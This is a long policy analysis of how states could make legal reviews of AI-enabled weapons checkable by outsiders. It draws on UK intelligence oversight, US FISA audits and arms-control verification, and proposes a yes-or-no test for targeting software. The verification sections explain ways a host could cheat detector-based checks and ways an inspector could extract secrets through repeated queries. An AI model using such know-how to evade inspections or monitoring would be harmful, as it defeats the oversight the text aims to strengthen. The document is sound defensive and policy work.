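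Neither JURIST nor Løvold reports whether the conference endorsed the GGE's elements, including the review clause. Endorsement would give the clause more political weight in the new talks, but the clause would still be part of an unfinished text. Under the consensus rule, any state can also block a proposal to publish results or admit an independent body. A binding duty to disclose anything about reviews is therefore very unlikely to come from the CCW before 2029.

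Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will have to look elsewhere. A smaller group of states could agree on more. The Netherlands already publishes opinions and Sweden releases documents on request, so they might accept a common format for these opinions and documents. But Russia would have no reason to join, and outsiders would learn most about the states that probably worry them least.

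### Whether sharing procedures is enough

Supporters of sharing review procedures argue that states can do so without releasing secrets, and that it has practical benefits. A state with no review system can copy one that works, and experienced reviewers may learn of a problem that nobody in their own country had considered. As more states describe their procedures, a ministry will find it harder to defend a weak one.

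The evidence that openness between states works is mixed. Estonia and Finland have formalised their review procedures and France has issued instructions, as supporters would hope, but these states might have done so anyway. Sanders and Cavdarski found that states' positions in the UN talks developed little between 2013 and 2023, despite repeated calls for exchange.

Critics object that even an excellent procedure leaves the results unchecked. Reviewers could follow every step using evidence from ten easy trials, and other governments would hear only about the steps. The Australian Human Rights Commission has complained that reviews depend on good faith, and this complaint also applies to a review that the ministry has described at an international meeting.

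Under the likelihood test, both sides seem to be right about different effects. Sharing can make more states careful, but it can also make it harder to tell which states are careful.

In another hypothetical case, there are 100 careful and 100 careless states. At first a detailed procedure is hard to write, so 80 of the careful states publish one and only 20 of the careless ones do. An outsider who sees such a document can be 80% confident that the state is careful. Then the expert meetings produce an excellent model procedure. All 100 careful states publish a version of it, but so do 80 of the careless ones. An outsider who sees the document can now be only about 56% confident that the state is careful.

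Suppose the meetings also persuade 30 of the careless states to become careful. That leaves 130 careful states and 70 careless ones, 56 of which still publish a copied procedure. An outsider would start with 65% confidence that a given state is careful, and reading its published procedure would raise that to only about 70%. The meetings would have done a great deal of good, even though the documents that came out of them would be weak evidence that a state is careful.

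The critics' remedies differ in value. Publishing only a verdict for each weapon would not help much. If all careful states and 90% of careless ones would announce that a system had passed, the announcement would raise an outsider's confidence that a state is careful from 50% to about 53%. A result is more convincing when it includes something a careless state would struggle to produce, such as the Dutch working group's warning about guidance kits that ground crews set incorrectly. The proposal for independent bodies is stronger because someone outside the ministry could compare the verdict with the evidence, provided the body can read the secret file and the state can't choose a compliant one.

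Whether disclosure is voluntary also affects what outsiders can infer from silence:

| Hypothetical scheme | Careful states that disclose | Careless states that disclose | Belief that a disclosing state is careful | Belief that a silent state is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 40% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| Compulsory | 95% | 60% | about 61% | about 11% |

Under the voluntary scheme, silence lowers the outsider's confidence that a state is careful only from 50% to 40%, since most careful states are silent too. Some will have security reasons, and others may have too few lawyers to prepare a paper for Geneva. The GGE's exceptions for national security and commercial secrets are reasonable, but any silent state can cite them as an excuse. Silence would be much more suspicious under a compulsory scheme, but disclosure would be weaker evidence of care because careless states would also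 fill in the form.

Sharing procedures is therefore worth supporting because reviewers can learn from it, particularly in the many states with no known procedure. Someone outside the reviewing authority still has to see the file to check the test record or whether the state followed the review's conclusion. Governments are unlikely to give a foreign body that access soon, but several already give similar access to domestic inspectors and committees.

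## Domestic overseers who may read the secret file

A cleared overseer is a person or body outside the reviewing authority that may read the secret file and report on it publicly. Many democracies already use such overseers to supervise intelligence agencies, whose files are at least as sensitive as a weapons review. The British system is worth studying because its overseer has publicly described how it works and how MI5, the domestic security service, misled the overseer.

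### How the British commissioner works

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, is a retired senior judge. His office, IPCO, checks how more than 600 public authorities use powers such as phone tapping and undercover agents. The prime minister appoints the commissioner to renewable three-year terms on the recommendation of senior judges, and normally can't dismiss him without a vote in both houses of Parliament.

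IPCO does not oversee weapons reviews. The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets the prime minister extend IPCO's work to the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence only "so far as engaging in intelligence activities". That might cover how analysts gathered information about a target, but probably not how the ministry's lawyers approved the software that selected the target. To have weapons reviews overseen, Parliament would have to widen IPCO's remit or set up another body.

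The commissioner has very broad access. Section 235 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* obliges anyone who holds or has held a post in a public authority to give him any documents he requires for his work and to help with his inspections, for instance by giving him access to their computer systems.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) reads the government's legal advice on some secret operations, under a limited waiver, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). This is an important precedent because British weapons reviews are also legal advice, which governments usually keep confidential. A ministry could otherwise refuse to show an overseer a review for that reason alone.

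Brian Leveson, the UK's investigatory powers commissioner, had to invoke his power to compel documents in 2024. In November 2023, his inspectors at the Foreign Office found that applications for secret activity overseas referred to documents they had not seen. The foreign secretary refused to release them, saying they fell outside the commissioner's remit, and the Foreign Office suggested that a summary of his conclusions was enough. No public authority had refused Leveson's office a document before. He made a formal request under the Investigatory Powers Act and asked the next foreign secretary to reconsider. The documents arrived in September 2024.

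A defence ministry could easily offer an overseer a summary of a weapons review that mentions 300 successful trials and leaves out the failed attempts that came before them. The overseer, rather than the ministry, therefore has to decide which documents are relevant.

### What the commissioner can publish

Every year the commissioner reports to the prime minister, who must publish the report and tell Parliament whether anything has been left out. The prime minister can withhold passages on grounds such as national security, after consulting the commissioner. IPCO wrote its first report, for 2017, in two parts, with the secret techniques and operations in a confidential annex. Leveson put everything for 2024 in the public report, and Starmer (2025) told Parliament that it contained nothing too sensitive to publish. Without a statement like that, readers can't tell whether a report is complete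 or censored. But publication was slow, coming nearly five months after Leveson submitted the report in July 2025.

The published report still included some embarrassing findings. MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, could not find a considerable number of devices such as USB sticks and laptops, some of which may have held top-secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN. An overseer controlled by the agencies would be much less likely to publish this than an independent one, so its inclusion makes the praise elsewhere in the report more believable.

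IPCO can also comment on powers that may never have been used. It said it was satisfied that the agencies had suitable procedures for national security notices, which are secret orders to telecoms companies, without confirming or denying that the government had issued any. An overseer could make a similar statement about a weapon whose existence is secret. Such a statement, like a published procedure, would be weak evidence about the testing.

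The commissioner also disagrees with the agencies in public. MI5 and GCHQ believed their code of practice let them invite telecoms companies to volunteer customers' data. Leveson called part of their argument "wholly unrealistic" and recorded an error, although he accepted that strict compliance would be unworkable. The dispute ended when the government removed the relevant paragraph from the code. Readers could follow the dispute and its outcome without learning which companies were involved.

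For a weapons review, the equivalent would be a public note that the overseer thought the test record inadequate and that the ministry fielded the weapon anyway. A minister could still change the rules afterwards, but voters and legislators would see it happen.

### Dutch reviewers and American auditors

IPCO both approves the use of intrusive powers and inspects how agencies use them. The Netherlands mostly divides these jobs between two bodies. The TIB checks whether a minister's permission to use certain powers is lawful before the intelligence services act on it, and its refusal is binding. The CTIVD investigates afterwards. It covers both the military and civilian intelligence services, has direct access to their systems, and publishes reports. Secret details go in a classified annex that selected legislators can read in confidence. Since 2024, a temporary law has moved some of the TIB's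 checks on cyber operations to the CTIVD.

A similar division would suit weapons reviews. A body that has approved a weapon has some reason to defend its decision, so a different body should check later whether the troops followed its conditions.

Auditors have the most practice at writing two versions of a report. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, often gives legislators a classified report and then publishes a version without the secrets. US government auditing standards require auditors to disclose that they left something out and why. The auditors also show the audited agency a draft and usually print its comments with their own reply, so a reader can see, for example, that the Pentagon rejected a recommendation and that the auditors stood by it.

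The main danger of producing a secret version and a public one is that the cuts remove criticism as well as secrets. An overseer of weapons reviews could guard against this by stating whether both versions reach the same conclusions. It could then publish a statement such as: "We read ten of the year's 50 reviews. Two rested on inadequate tests, and in one case the unit never received the conditions of use. The ministry disputes one of these findings." This would tell outsiders about the testing and whether the military followed the reviews' conclusions, without naming a weapon.

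### Who chooses the files

Suppose ten of the 50 reviews are deficient. If the ministry chooses which ten the overseer reads, it can hand over ten sound ones.

If the overseer draws ten at random instead, the chance of missing all the deficient ones is:

(40/50) × (39/49) × (38/48) × … × (31/41) ≈ 8%

So the overseer has about a 92% chance of drawing at least one. The method is much less good at catching rare failures:

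| Deficient reviews among 50 | Chance that ten random files include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 92% |

These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every deficient review it reads. If it recognises only half of them, perhaps because nobody on its staff understands machine learning, the 92% drops to about 67%.

How much a clean audit should persuade an outsider depends on the overseer's expertise and on who chooses the files. Suppose a careful state has one deficient review in 50, a careless state has ten in 50, and an outsider thinks the state is equally likely to be either kind. A clean random audit by an expert overseer raises the outsider's confidence that the state is careful from 50% to about 91%. If the overseer spots only half the deficient reviews, that confidence rises to 73%. If the ministry chose the files, it stays at 50%.

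Random sampling also depends on a complete list. Before inspecting MI5's handling of its agents, IPCO receives a list of every agent MI5 authorised in the period. MI5 can point out cases that need attention, but IPCO also selects cases itself (IPCO, 2025). A list for weapons should include equipment that never reached a full review, such as the British "non-reviews" and weapons that a service withdrew after an informal warning.

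Overseers should also pick some files deliberately, such as those for the most autonomous weapons, but they can't use these to estimate how often reviews are deficient overall. In a country like Sweden, which completed two or three reviews a year, they could read every one.

### When the file misleads its readers

Full access helps little if the documents are wrong or officials lie about them. IPCO learned this from the case of Agent X, whom the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* describes as a violent neo-Nazi working for MI5.

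MI5's policy is never to confirm or deny who its agents are. In 2022 IPCO's inspectors read the file and concluded that MI5 had disclosed the agent's role to the BBC. They showed MI5 a draft of their report, as they normally do, so that it could correct factual mistakes. MI5 insisted it had kept to the policy, and Leveson asked for documents from the time to support this. MI5 had none, but gave him firm assurances and copies of evidence it had prepared for a court case against the BBC. IPCO then removed the finding from its report.

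The inspectors had been right. In July 2025 the High Court found that MI5 had misled IPCO as well as the courts. A later investigation led by Leveson's deputy established that the officer who spoke to the BBC journalist had known throughout what he had done, and that others in MI5 had known too. Agent X's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). Leveson said that failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability".

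IPCO kept and strengthened its criticism of MI5's poor records. It should probably have kept the other finding too, and added that MI5 disputed it but could produce no record. An overseer of weapons reviews will face the same choice when a ministry blames a bad trial on a sensor fault but can't find the log. In the MI5 case, a BBC journalist had heard the disclosure himself. A weapons trial will seldom have such a witness outside the government and its contractors.

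American surveillance applications provide stronger evidence against relying on cleared readers. To monitor someone in the United States as a suspected foreign agent, the FBI must normally persuade a secret court, whose judges read the classified application. The judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019), the Justice Department's inspector general found that three separate, hand-picked teams had made 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications.

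The inspector general then began an audit of 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices to check whether the Page case was exceptional, and reported the first results in a March 2020 memorandum. FBI agents are supposed to keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application.

| Result | Applications |
|---|---|
| FBI could not find the supporting file | 4 |
| Errors or unsupported statements found | 25 |
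| No problem found | 0 |

The 25 applications averaged about 20 problems each, and one had around 65. The auditors did not judge how serious the problems were, and the Justice Department and the FBI later classed only a few as material. Many may have been as trivial as a wrong date. The audit is still discouraging, because the judges had already approved the applications and the FBI's lawyers had their own system of accuracy checks. Field offices knew in advance which applications those lawyers would examine, so they had time to tidy the files.

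The judges saw only what the FBI gave them, so they couldn't tell what it had left out. The inspector general's staff found the errors by comparing the applications with the documents they were based on. An overseer of weapons reviews that reads only the legal advice would have the same problem as the judges. For at least a few files each year, it should also check the lawyer's figures against the original trial logs, including those from abandoned tests, without telling the ministry beforehand which files it will choose.

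As another safeguard, anyone, including current and former staff of the authorities IPCO oversees, can bring it serious concerns. IPCO received only three such disclosures in 2024, but an engineer who knows that a contractor discarded the bad trials could save an overseer months of work.

### What British legislators asked

In its 2023 inquiry, the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee questioned defence ministers and officials about legal reviews. *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) shows that the committee learned little.

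The Bishop of Coventry asked how long a review takes. The general giving evidence promised to answer later, and the minister, James Cartlidge, later said he was not sure the ministry had a database of average times. He said an urgent review could be very quick, while one for a complex system could take far longer.

Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked whether an AI system that even its builders did not understand could pass a review. Paul Lincoln, a senior official, did not answer directly but said that a system had to be demonstrably reliable. Browne also asked when the ministry would resume publishing the outcomes of reviews, as he believed it once had and the Americans still did. (The American reviews are in fact classified.) Cartlidge answered that publication was subject to national security, but agreed to try to send the committee worked examples of how weapons had been assessed.

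In its report that December, the committee asked the government to show Parliament that it had an effective process for reviewing AI-enabled weapons, with thresholds for when a weapon that keeps learning needs a new review. It added that "arguments of secrecy must not be used to sidestep accountability".

The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) gave few details about legal reviews. It said that reviews were iterative, that a new one would be appropriate if an update materially changed a weapon, and that the process would have to adapt to AI, but it set no thresholds. On classified programmes, it promised Parliament "suitable information" through "appropriate mechanisms" and pointed to the private briefings the ministry had given the committee.

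Private briefings are better than nothing, but the ministry decides what goes into them. The committee could not ask for a random sample of reviews or check a minister's answer against a file.

The ministry also has a panel of outside experts and insiders who advise it on AI ethics. The UK Government agreed to publish the minutes of the panel's first six meetings and was considering whether independent experts could look at sensitive cases. The panel could become a cleared overseer, but it would need a different chair. Lincoln, the ministry's second permanent secretary, chaired it at the time and was also responsible for carrying out the ministry's AI strategy.

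### What Congress is supposed to receive

American legislators have a stronger right to information, at least on paper. In December 2024, when Pentagon officials were still tight-lipped about which weapons had gone through senior approval under Directive 3000.09, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported, Congress passed a defence act requiring an annual report on the subject. Under US Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the defence secretary must send the congressional defence committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapons:

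- those that senior officials have approved, with dates
- those that received a waiver from senior review, with dates
- those still under review
- those that officials did not approve

The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement lasts until the end of 2029. Each report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The act doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, so the lack of a public copy would not show that the Pentagon had missed its deadline.

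The fourth list is the most valuable, because even a few entries would suggest that officials sometimes refuse approval. An empty list would be harder to interpret, since the Pentagon might be approving everything or developers might be withdrawing weapons when they expect a refusal. The list of waivers would help legislators notice if an exception for urgent needs had become routine.

But the lists concern senior approval, which is separate from the legal review. The Pentagon compiles them itself, and the act does not require it to include the lawyers' conclusions, the conditions they recommended or any test results. To find out how many trials a particular weapon had passed, legislators would have to ask further questions or send in an auditor.

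### The school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows how much outsiders may still not know after a disaster. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

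Press reports citing American officials blamed the strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude model at the time. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

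Each of the officials' explanations would raise a different question about the review. If the intelligence was outdated, the question is whether the testers ever gave Maven old records of a building that had since become a school. If staff relied on the software too much, the question is whether the trials included tired analysts working at wartime speed or only the program. If somebody ignored a warning, the tests may have been sound, and the failure may have come from a commander who disregarded a condition of use. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether a lawyer reviewed Maven as a weapon, or which version was reviewed.

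A cleared overseer could answer most of these questions in a page, without releasing an image or an error rate. It could say whether a review took place before the war, whether the tests covered outdated records, and whether the unit had received the reviewers' conditions. Officers could still mislead it, as MI5 misled IPCO, so it would need the system's logs as well as their testimony.

Other countries are building similar systems. *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, by the campaign group Drone Wars, quotes a description of a targeting "web" in which AI manages data from satellites, drones, phones and ships. The system would help its human supervisors rank targets and allocate them to weapons.

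Neither that web nor Maven is clearly a lethal autonomous weapon if a person approves each strike. The Pentagon could therefore omit Maven from its Section 1066 report to Congress, and the report would still be complete and accurate. Congress could close this gap by requiring the lists to include targeting software, with the date of the last legal review and the version the lawyers examined.

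## Arms-control inspections that protect secrets

Domestic overseers can reassure a country's own citizens, but a rival government has little reason to trust them. Arms-control negotiators have worked for decades on a similar problem, since foreign inspectors may need to check claims about weapons plants and warheads while the owner keeps the designs secret. The three main methods they have developed are inspections under agreed limits, machines that show only a yes-or-no result, and a way to compare two warheads without recording what either looks like.

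### What a state may cover up

The first method is managed access, in which inspectors enter a sensitive site under limits agreed with its owner. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses it for challenge inspections, which a member state can demand if it suspects another of breaking the treaty. The rules appear in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

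At least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, the accused state learns which site they want to see. Within 12 hours of their arrival it must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and within 108 hours of their arrival it must let the inspectors in. No inspector may be a national of either the accusing or the accused state.

Once they are inside, the state must allow "the greatest degree of access" it can, but it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. For example, it may:

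- remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers
- limit chemical analysis to whether a listed substance is present or absent
- let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which the inspectors choose
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered does not break the treaty. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses access altogether, it must try to settle the suspicion another way. The state may cite national security to hide a machine, but not to conceal a violation.

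These rules look sensible, but states have little experience of using them. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) calls such a request "uncharted territory".

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has a similar arrangement. An agreement called the Additional Protocol lets its inspectors visit more places. If a state asks for managed access, the IAEA must arrange it and protect the state's confidential information, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a fact sheet from the US nuclear security agency, NNSA.

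Thirteen European states signed a version of this agreement in 1998, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1998 Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (1998). A state can request limits to protect commercial secrets and information that would help someone build a bomb, but the limits must still let the IAEA give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material.

A defence ministry could accept the same bargain for a weapons review. It could black out part of the file but would then have to give the inspector other evidence on the same point.

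### An imaginary bomb in Norway

The United Kingdom and Norway have tested managed access in much more detail than the treaties describe it. They began in 2007, the first time a state with nuclear weapons had worked with a state without them on checking that warheads are dismantled.

In the main exercise, in June 2009, the British and Norwegians swapped roles. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear power dismantling its "Odin" bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania". The bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium, so nobody could learn anything dangerous.

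Torland made inspectors give up their phones and watches, pass through a metal detector and write in numbered notepads, which the hosts read before any notes left the building. Torland's staff took the measurements while the inspectors watched. The inspectors could add their own glitter to the seals on containers and doors, which gave each seal a random pattern. They could photograph the pattern and compare it later, so the hosts couldn't secretly replace a seal.

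The inspectors were highly confident that the object they saw at the start was the one that reached the final store. However, Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) admitted that none of their measurements could confirm that it was an Odin bomb, which they call the "initialisation problem". Even if inspectors track a sealed box perfectly, they can be wrong about what it held at the start.

The exercise also exposed some practical weaknesses:

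- Torland covered tools that its staff needed during the work, so the inspectors could not seal them, and the covers could have hidden stolen material.
- At times there were more inspectors than hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.
- Harmless answers could add up to a secret (the mosaic effect), so the two governments suggested that a host agree to requests only in principle until it has seen all of them.

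Another exercise took place at a British nuclear weapons site in December 2010, this time with British hosts and Norwegian inspectors. The hosts had instructions to put security first and to respond to requests rather than volunteer help. They withheld the building's plans, would not discuss how the containers were made, and described the building's purpose ambiguously.

According to *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015), the Norwegians left with an incomplete picture of the site and could not work out a suitable inspection strategy. Inspectors in 2009 had called Torland's cooperation "exemplary". A host can therefore make an inspection nearly useless by being too cautious, even if it hides no violation and breaks no agreed rule.

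The two governments concluded that inspectors and hosts should settle detailed procedures well before a visit. They also recommended asking why each piece of information is classified, because hosts could share some of it with inspectors without making it public. Asking this would also help in a weapons review. A ministry might classify a whole trial report because of two radar figures, even though an inspector needs only the number of trials and failures.

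### A machine that answers only yes or no

The second method is an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows inspectors only a yes or no. It is needed because even a cooperative host can't let inspectors see some measurements. An ordinary radiation detector, for example, can reveal the exact composition of the plutonium in a warhead.

The best-known design came from the Trilateral Initiative, a project that the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. The two countries had surplus weapons plutonium and wanted the IAEA to be able to confirm that it stayed out of their weapons programmes. They needed a way for the IAEA to reach what it called "credible and independent conclusions" without learning how to design a bomb.

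The device would answer three questions about a closed container:

1. Does it contain plutonium?
2. Is the plutonium weapons-grade, with less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239?
3. Is there more of it than an agreed minimum mass?

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001), written by people from all three parties, describes how such a system would work. Detectors inside a shielded enclosure measure the container's radiation. A very simple computer without a hard drive compares the results with the thresholds and keeps the secret data only in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power to erase the data.

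The host must trust the inspection device to hide its secrets, and the inspector must trust the device's results to be accurate. A device that always showed a green light would meet only the first requirement. Glaser, Barak and Goldston call the host's check of the device "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication" in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*.

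It is hard to build an inspection device that both the inspectors and the inspected state can trust, because whoever last had it alone could have altered it. In *Verification Is Possible*, Mayhew (2021) explains that if the IAEA supplied the device, American or Russian experts would examine it by secret methods. If they rejected it, they might neither give a reason nor return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would have to make sure they had not tampered with it. The IAEA, the United States and Russia decided that they would have to design, build and test the equipment together.

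The device also has two modes. In "open" mode it measures an unclassified sample and the inspector can see all the data. In "secure" mode it measures a secret object and the inspector sees only the lights. The measuring equipment receives no signal about which mode is on, so nobody can program it to give false results in only one of them. *AVNG authentication features*, which is about a version of the device built in Russia, adds the safeguard of taking the measurements in random order.

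Secrecy made faults harder to diagnose. Two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the engineers could not see what was going wrong. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host private access to the error codes through a link that the host could not use to alter the results.

The United States and Russia never used the device for its intended purpose. They ended the initiative in 2002, before agreeing on how to authenticate the equipment or what would make a transfer of plutonium irreversible. Scientists from the two countries kept working on the device and demonstrated the Russian-built version in Sarov in June 2009, according to *AVNG system demonstration*. Mayhew concludes that political will ran out before the technology was ready, and that experts should therefore keep developing such tools even when no treaty is expected soon.

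Britain and Norway built their own information barrier from standard electronic parts. An inspector can ask the host to replace a module, then take the original apart to look for changes. The two countries tested the device on plutonium in Scotland in 2012, but in 2015 they still described it as a research tool.

Their experience led them to distinguish trust from confidence. Trust is a belief about the other side's intentions, while confidence depends on evidence. Allies may trust each other even when they have very little ability to detect cheating. Rivals need an inspection that gives them high confidence without any trust.

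### Comparing warheads without recording their design

An information barrier collects secret data and is designed to contain them. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a third method, which avoids recording the secret. The method is based on zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else about it.

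One test compares a warhead with a reference warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. A machine fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the pattern of counts is like an X-ray of the warhead and would normally be highly classified.

To hide the pattern, the host loads the detectors beforehand with the opposite pattern, adding more counts where the warhead lets fewer neutrons through. After the test of a genuine warhead, every detector should show the same count, which both sides agreed on in advance.

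Suppose that number is 10,000, and that 2,000 neutrons should register at one detector when the warhead is genuine. The host secretly preloads that detector with 8,000 counts. These figures are only an illustration:

| Object and preload | Counts already in the detector | Counts from the object | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine warhead, honest preload | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Fake, honest preload | 8,000 | 1,500 | 9,500 |
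| Fake, preload adjusted to match | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |
| Genuine warhead, preload meant for the fake | 8,500 | 2,000 | 10,500 |

Neutron counts vary randomly, with a standard deviation equal to the square root of the expected count. For an expected count of 10,000, the standard deviation is 100, so a reading of 9,500 is five standard deviations low. A genuine warhead would give a reading that low only about once in 3.5 million measurements.

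The preload has to vary randomly too. If the host always preloaded 8,000 counts, all the variation would come from the 2,000 neutrons passing through the warhead, and the standard deviation would be about 45 instead of 100. An inspector who saw enough readings could work backwards from 45 to the secret figure of 2,000.

The third row of the table shows how a host might cheat. If it knows the fake will add only 1,500 counts, it can preload 8,500 to reach exactly 10,000. To prevent this, the protocol has the host prepare two detectors and lets the inspector decide which one to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead under test. If the host prepares one honest and one adjusted detector, there is a 50% chance that the inspector will switch them. The readings would then be 10,500 and 9,500, revealing the fraud. If the host and inspector run the test five times, with new detectors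 each time, the host has about a 3% chance of escaping detection in every test.

A host could cheat more subtly by preloading both detectors with 8,250 counts. The readings would then be 10,250 and 9,750, each only 2.5 standard deviations from the expected count, but repeated measurements would expose the pattern. Cheating also risks revealing the host's secrets, because the readings are uninformative only when the two warheads match.

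*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The detectors were tubes of gel containing tiny droplets, which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no electronics, so neither side can hack them. The team used seven detectors at a time and collected about 1,200 bubbles in each.

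An arrangement identical to the reference passed, and its readings looked like random noise. The team also tried four fakes, and three failed by a huge margin, including one with an extra steel block and one with a steel block missing.

The fourth fake had an aluminium block instead of a steel one. A genuine object would produce readings at least as odd as this fake's only 1.3% of the time. That is suspicious but hardly conclusive, and the team recommended a stricter threshold or more testing for such cases. The experiment shows that the principle works on simple objects, but it did not involve nuclear material.

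In a later test, reported in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), researchers placed a filter between the object and a single detector to scramble the signal physically before anyone recorded it. They compared the scrambled signal from a candidate object with that from the reference. They describe the result as a proof of feasibility, so it is still far from a working inspection system.

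Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, raised the more basic objection that the test proves only that objects match. If the inspectors have no independent reason to believe that the reference is a warhead, every object could pass even if all of them were empty containers. Glaser and his co-authors suggest taking the reference from a deployed weapon, since a state is unlikely to rely on dummies for its defence. The critics accepted that this might help, but thought it would be hard to establish that the reference was authentic.

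The critics also pointed out that a cryptographic proof of this kind convinces only the person who takes part, because anyone else might suspect that the two sides staged it. In arms control, both governments usually want other countries to believe the result. Like those countries, a humanitarian body or a parliament judging a weapons review would hear about a green light from people who were in the room.

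### A yes-or-no test for targeting software

Several of these ideas could help outsiders check an AI-enabled weapon. Suppose two rivals want to know whether each other's targeting software often mistakes civilians for soldiers. They could adapt the information barrier as follows:

1. They agree on one question, such as whether the software wrongly attacks civilians more than once in 300 simulated encounters.
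2. Together they build an isolated computer that runs the simulations and shows only a green or red light.
3. They check the computer in open mode with unclassified programs whose error rates they already know. A bad program should turn the light red.
4. The host loads its secret software. Only then do the inspectors choose 300 encounters at random from a large set that both sides have approved.
5. The light comes on, and the computer erases everything else.

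Choosing the encounters last matters for the same reason as switching the detectors. The host can't tune its software to pass specific encounters if it doesn't know which ones will be chosen.

The two sides would also have to decide how strict the test should be. In this hypothetical comparison, a careful state's software wrongly attacks in 0.1% of encounters and a careless state's in 1%, and an outsider begins with even odds that the state is careful:

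| Rule for a green light | Careful states that pass | Careless states that pass | Belief that the state is careful after green | After red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrongful attack in 300 | 74% | 5% | 94% | 21% |
| At most one in 300 | 96% | 20% | 83% | 4% |

Under the stricter rule a green light is more convincing, but about a quarter of careful states would fail, so few governments would volunteer. Running more simulations would help both sides. With 3,000 encounters and a limit of ten wrongful attacks, nearly all careful states would pass and almost no careless ones would. The remaining doubt would be whether the simulated civilians behave like real ones.

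The number of questions must also be small. A single yes or no reveals little, but an inspector who could keep changing the pass mark could find the error rate by repeatedly halving the range. Given enough simulations, ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of the original range. An inspector who could do this separately for fog, night and snow would learn in which conditions the system makes the most errors, and therefore when to attack. The Trilateral Initiative avoided this by fixing three questions in advance.

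Such a test would give rivals evidence for the third claim, about the test record, without anyone publishing the record.

### Where the comparison with warheads fails

A yes-or-no device can compare a mass of plutonium with a threshold, but nobody can program it to decide whether a lawyer was right to accept "adequate safeguards". There is also no reference review that every lawful review should match, because excellent reviews of different weapons would have little in common. Identical reviews might even suggest copying.

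Managed access would work better for the legal part of the file than for the technical evidence, because a person can read the lawyer's reasoning with the sensitive passages covered. The chemical weapons rules protect equipment and information unrelated to chemical weapons, but in a weapons review the secret is often the evidence itself, such as the software's error rate in fog.

The rule on alternative proof might still help. If the ministry hid the error rates from the other inspectors, it could let one inspector whom both sides accept compare them with the conditions of use. That inspector could then report, without naming any settings, that the conditions exclude every setting in which the system missed its pass mark. The other inspectors would have to rely on a colleague's word, but that is better than relying on the word of the ministry.

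A bigger difficulty is that the chemical weapons rules can keep inspectors outside a site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, while the host records the vehicles leaving. That delay makes some sense for tanks of chemicals, but it would give a defence ministry more than four days to rewrite its trial logs. An official could also carry the originals out in a pocket, because inspectors may not search people leaving the site. An inspection of a review file would therefore need some way to lock the file's contents before anyone asked to see them.

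Warheads are also easier to count and track than software. Torland declared ten Odin bombs, and the inspectors could seal the container of the one they were tracking. A state can copy targeting software onto a thousand drones in an afternoon and replace it overnight without breaking a seal on any of them.

The initialisation problem also arises here, because the program on the test computer might not be the one the forces use. Inspectors could borrow the idea of taking a reference from a deployed weapon by choosing a drone at random from an operational unit, copying its software under the host's supervision and running the test on that copy. To detect later changes, they would need to return at short notice and check that other drones carried the same version.

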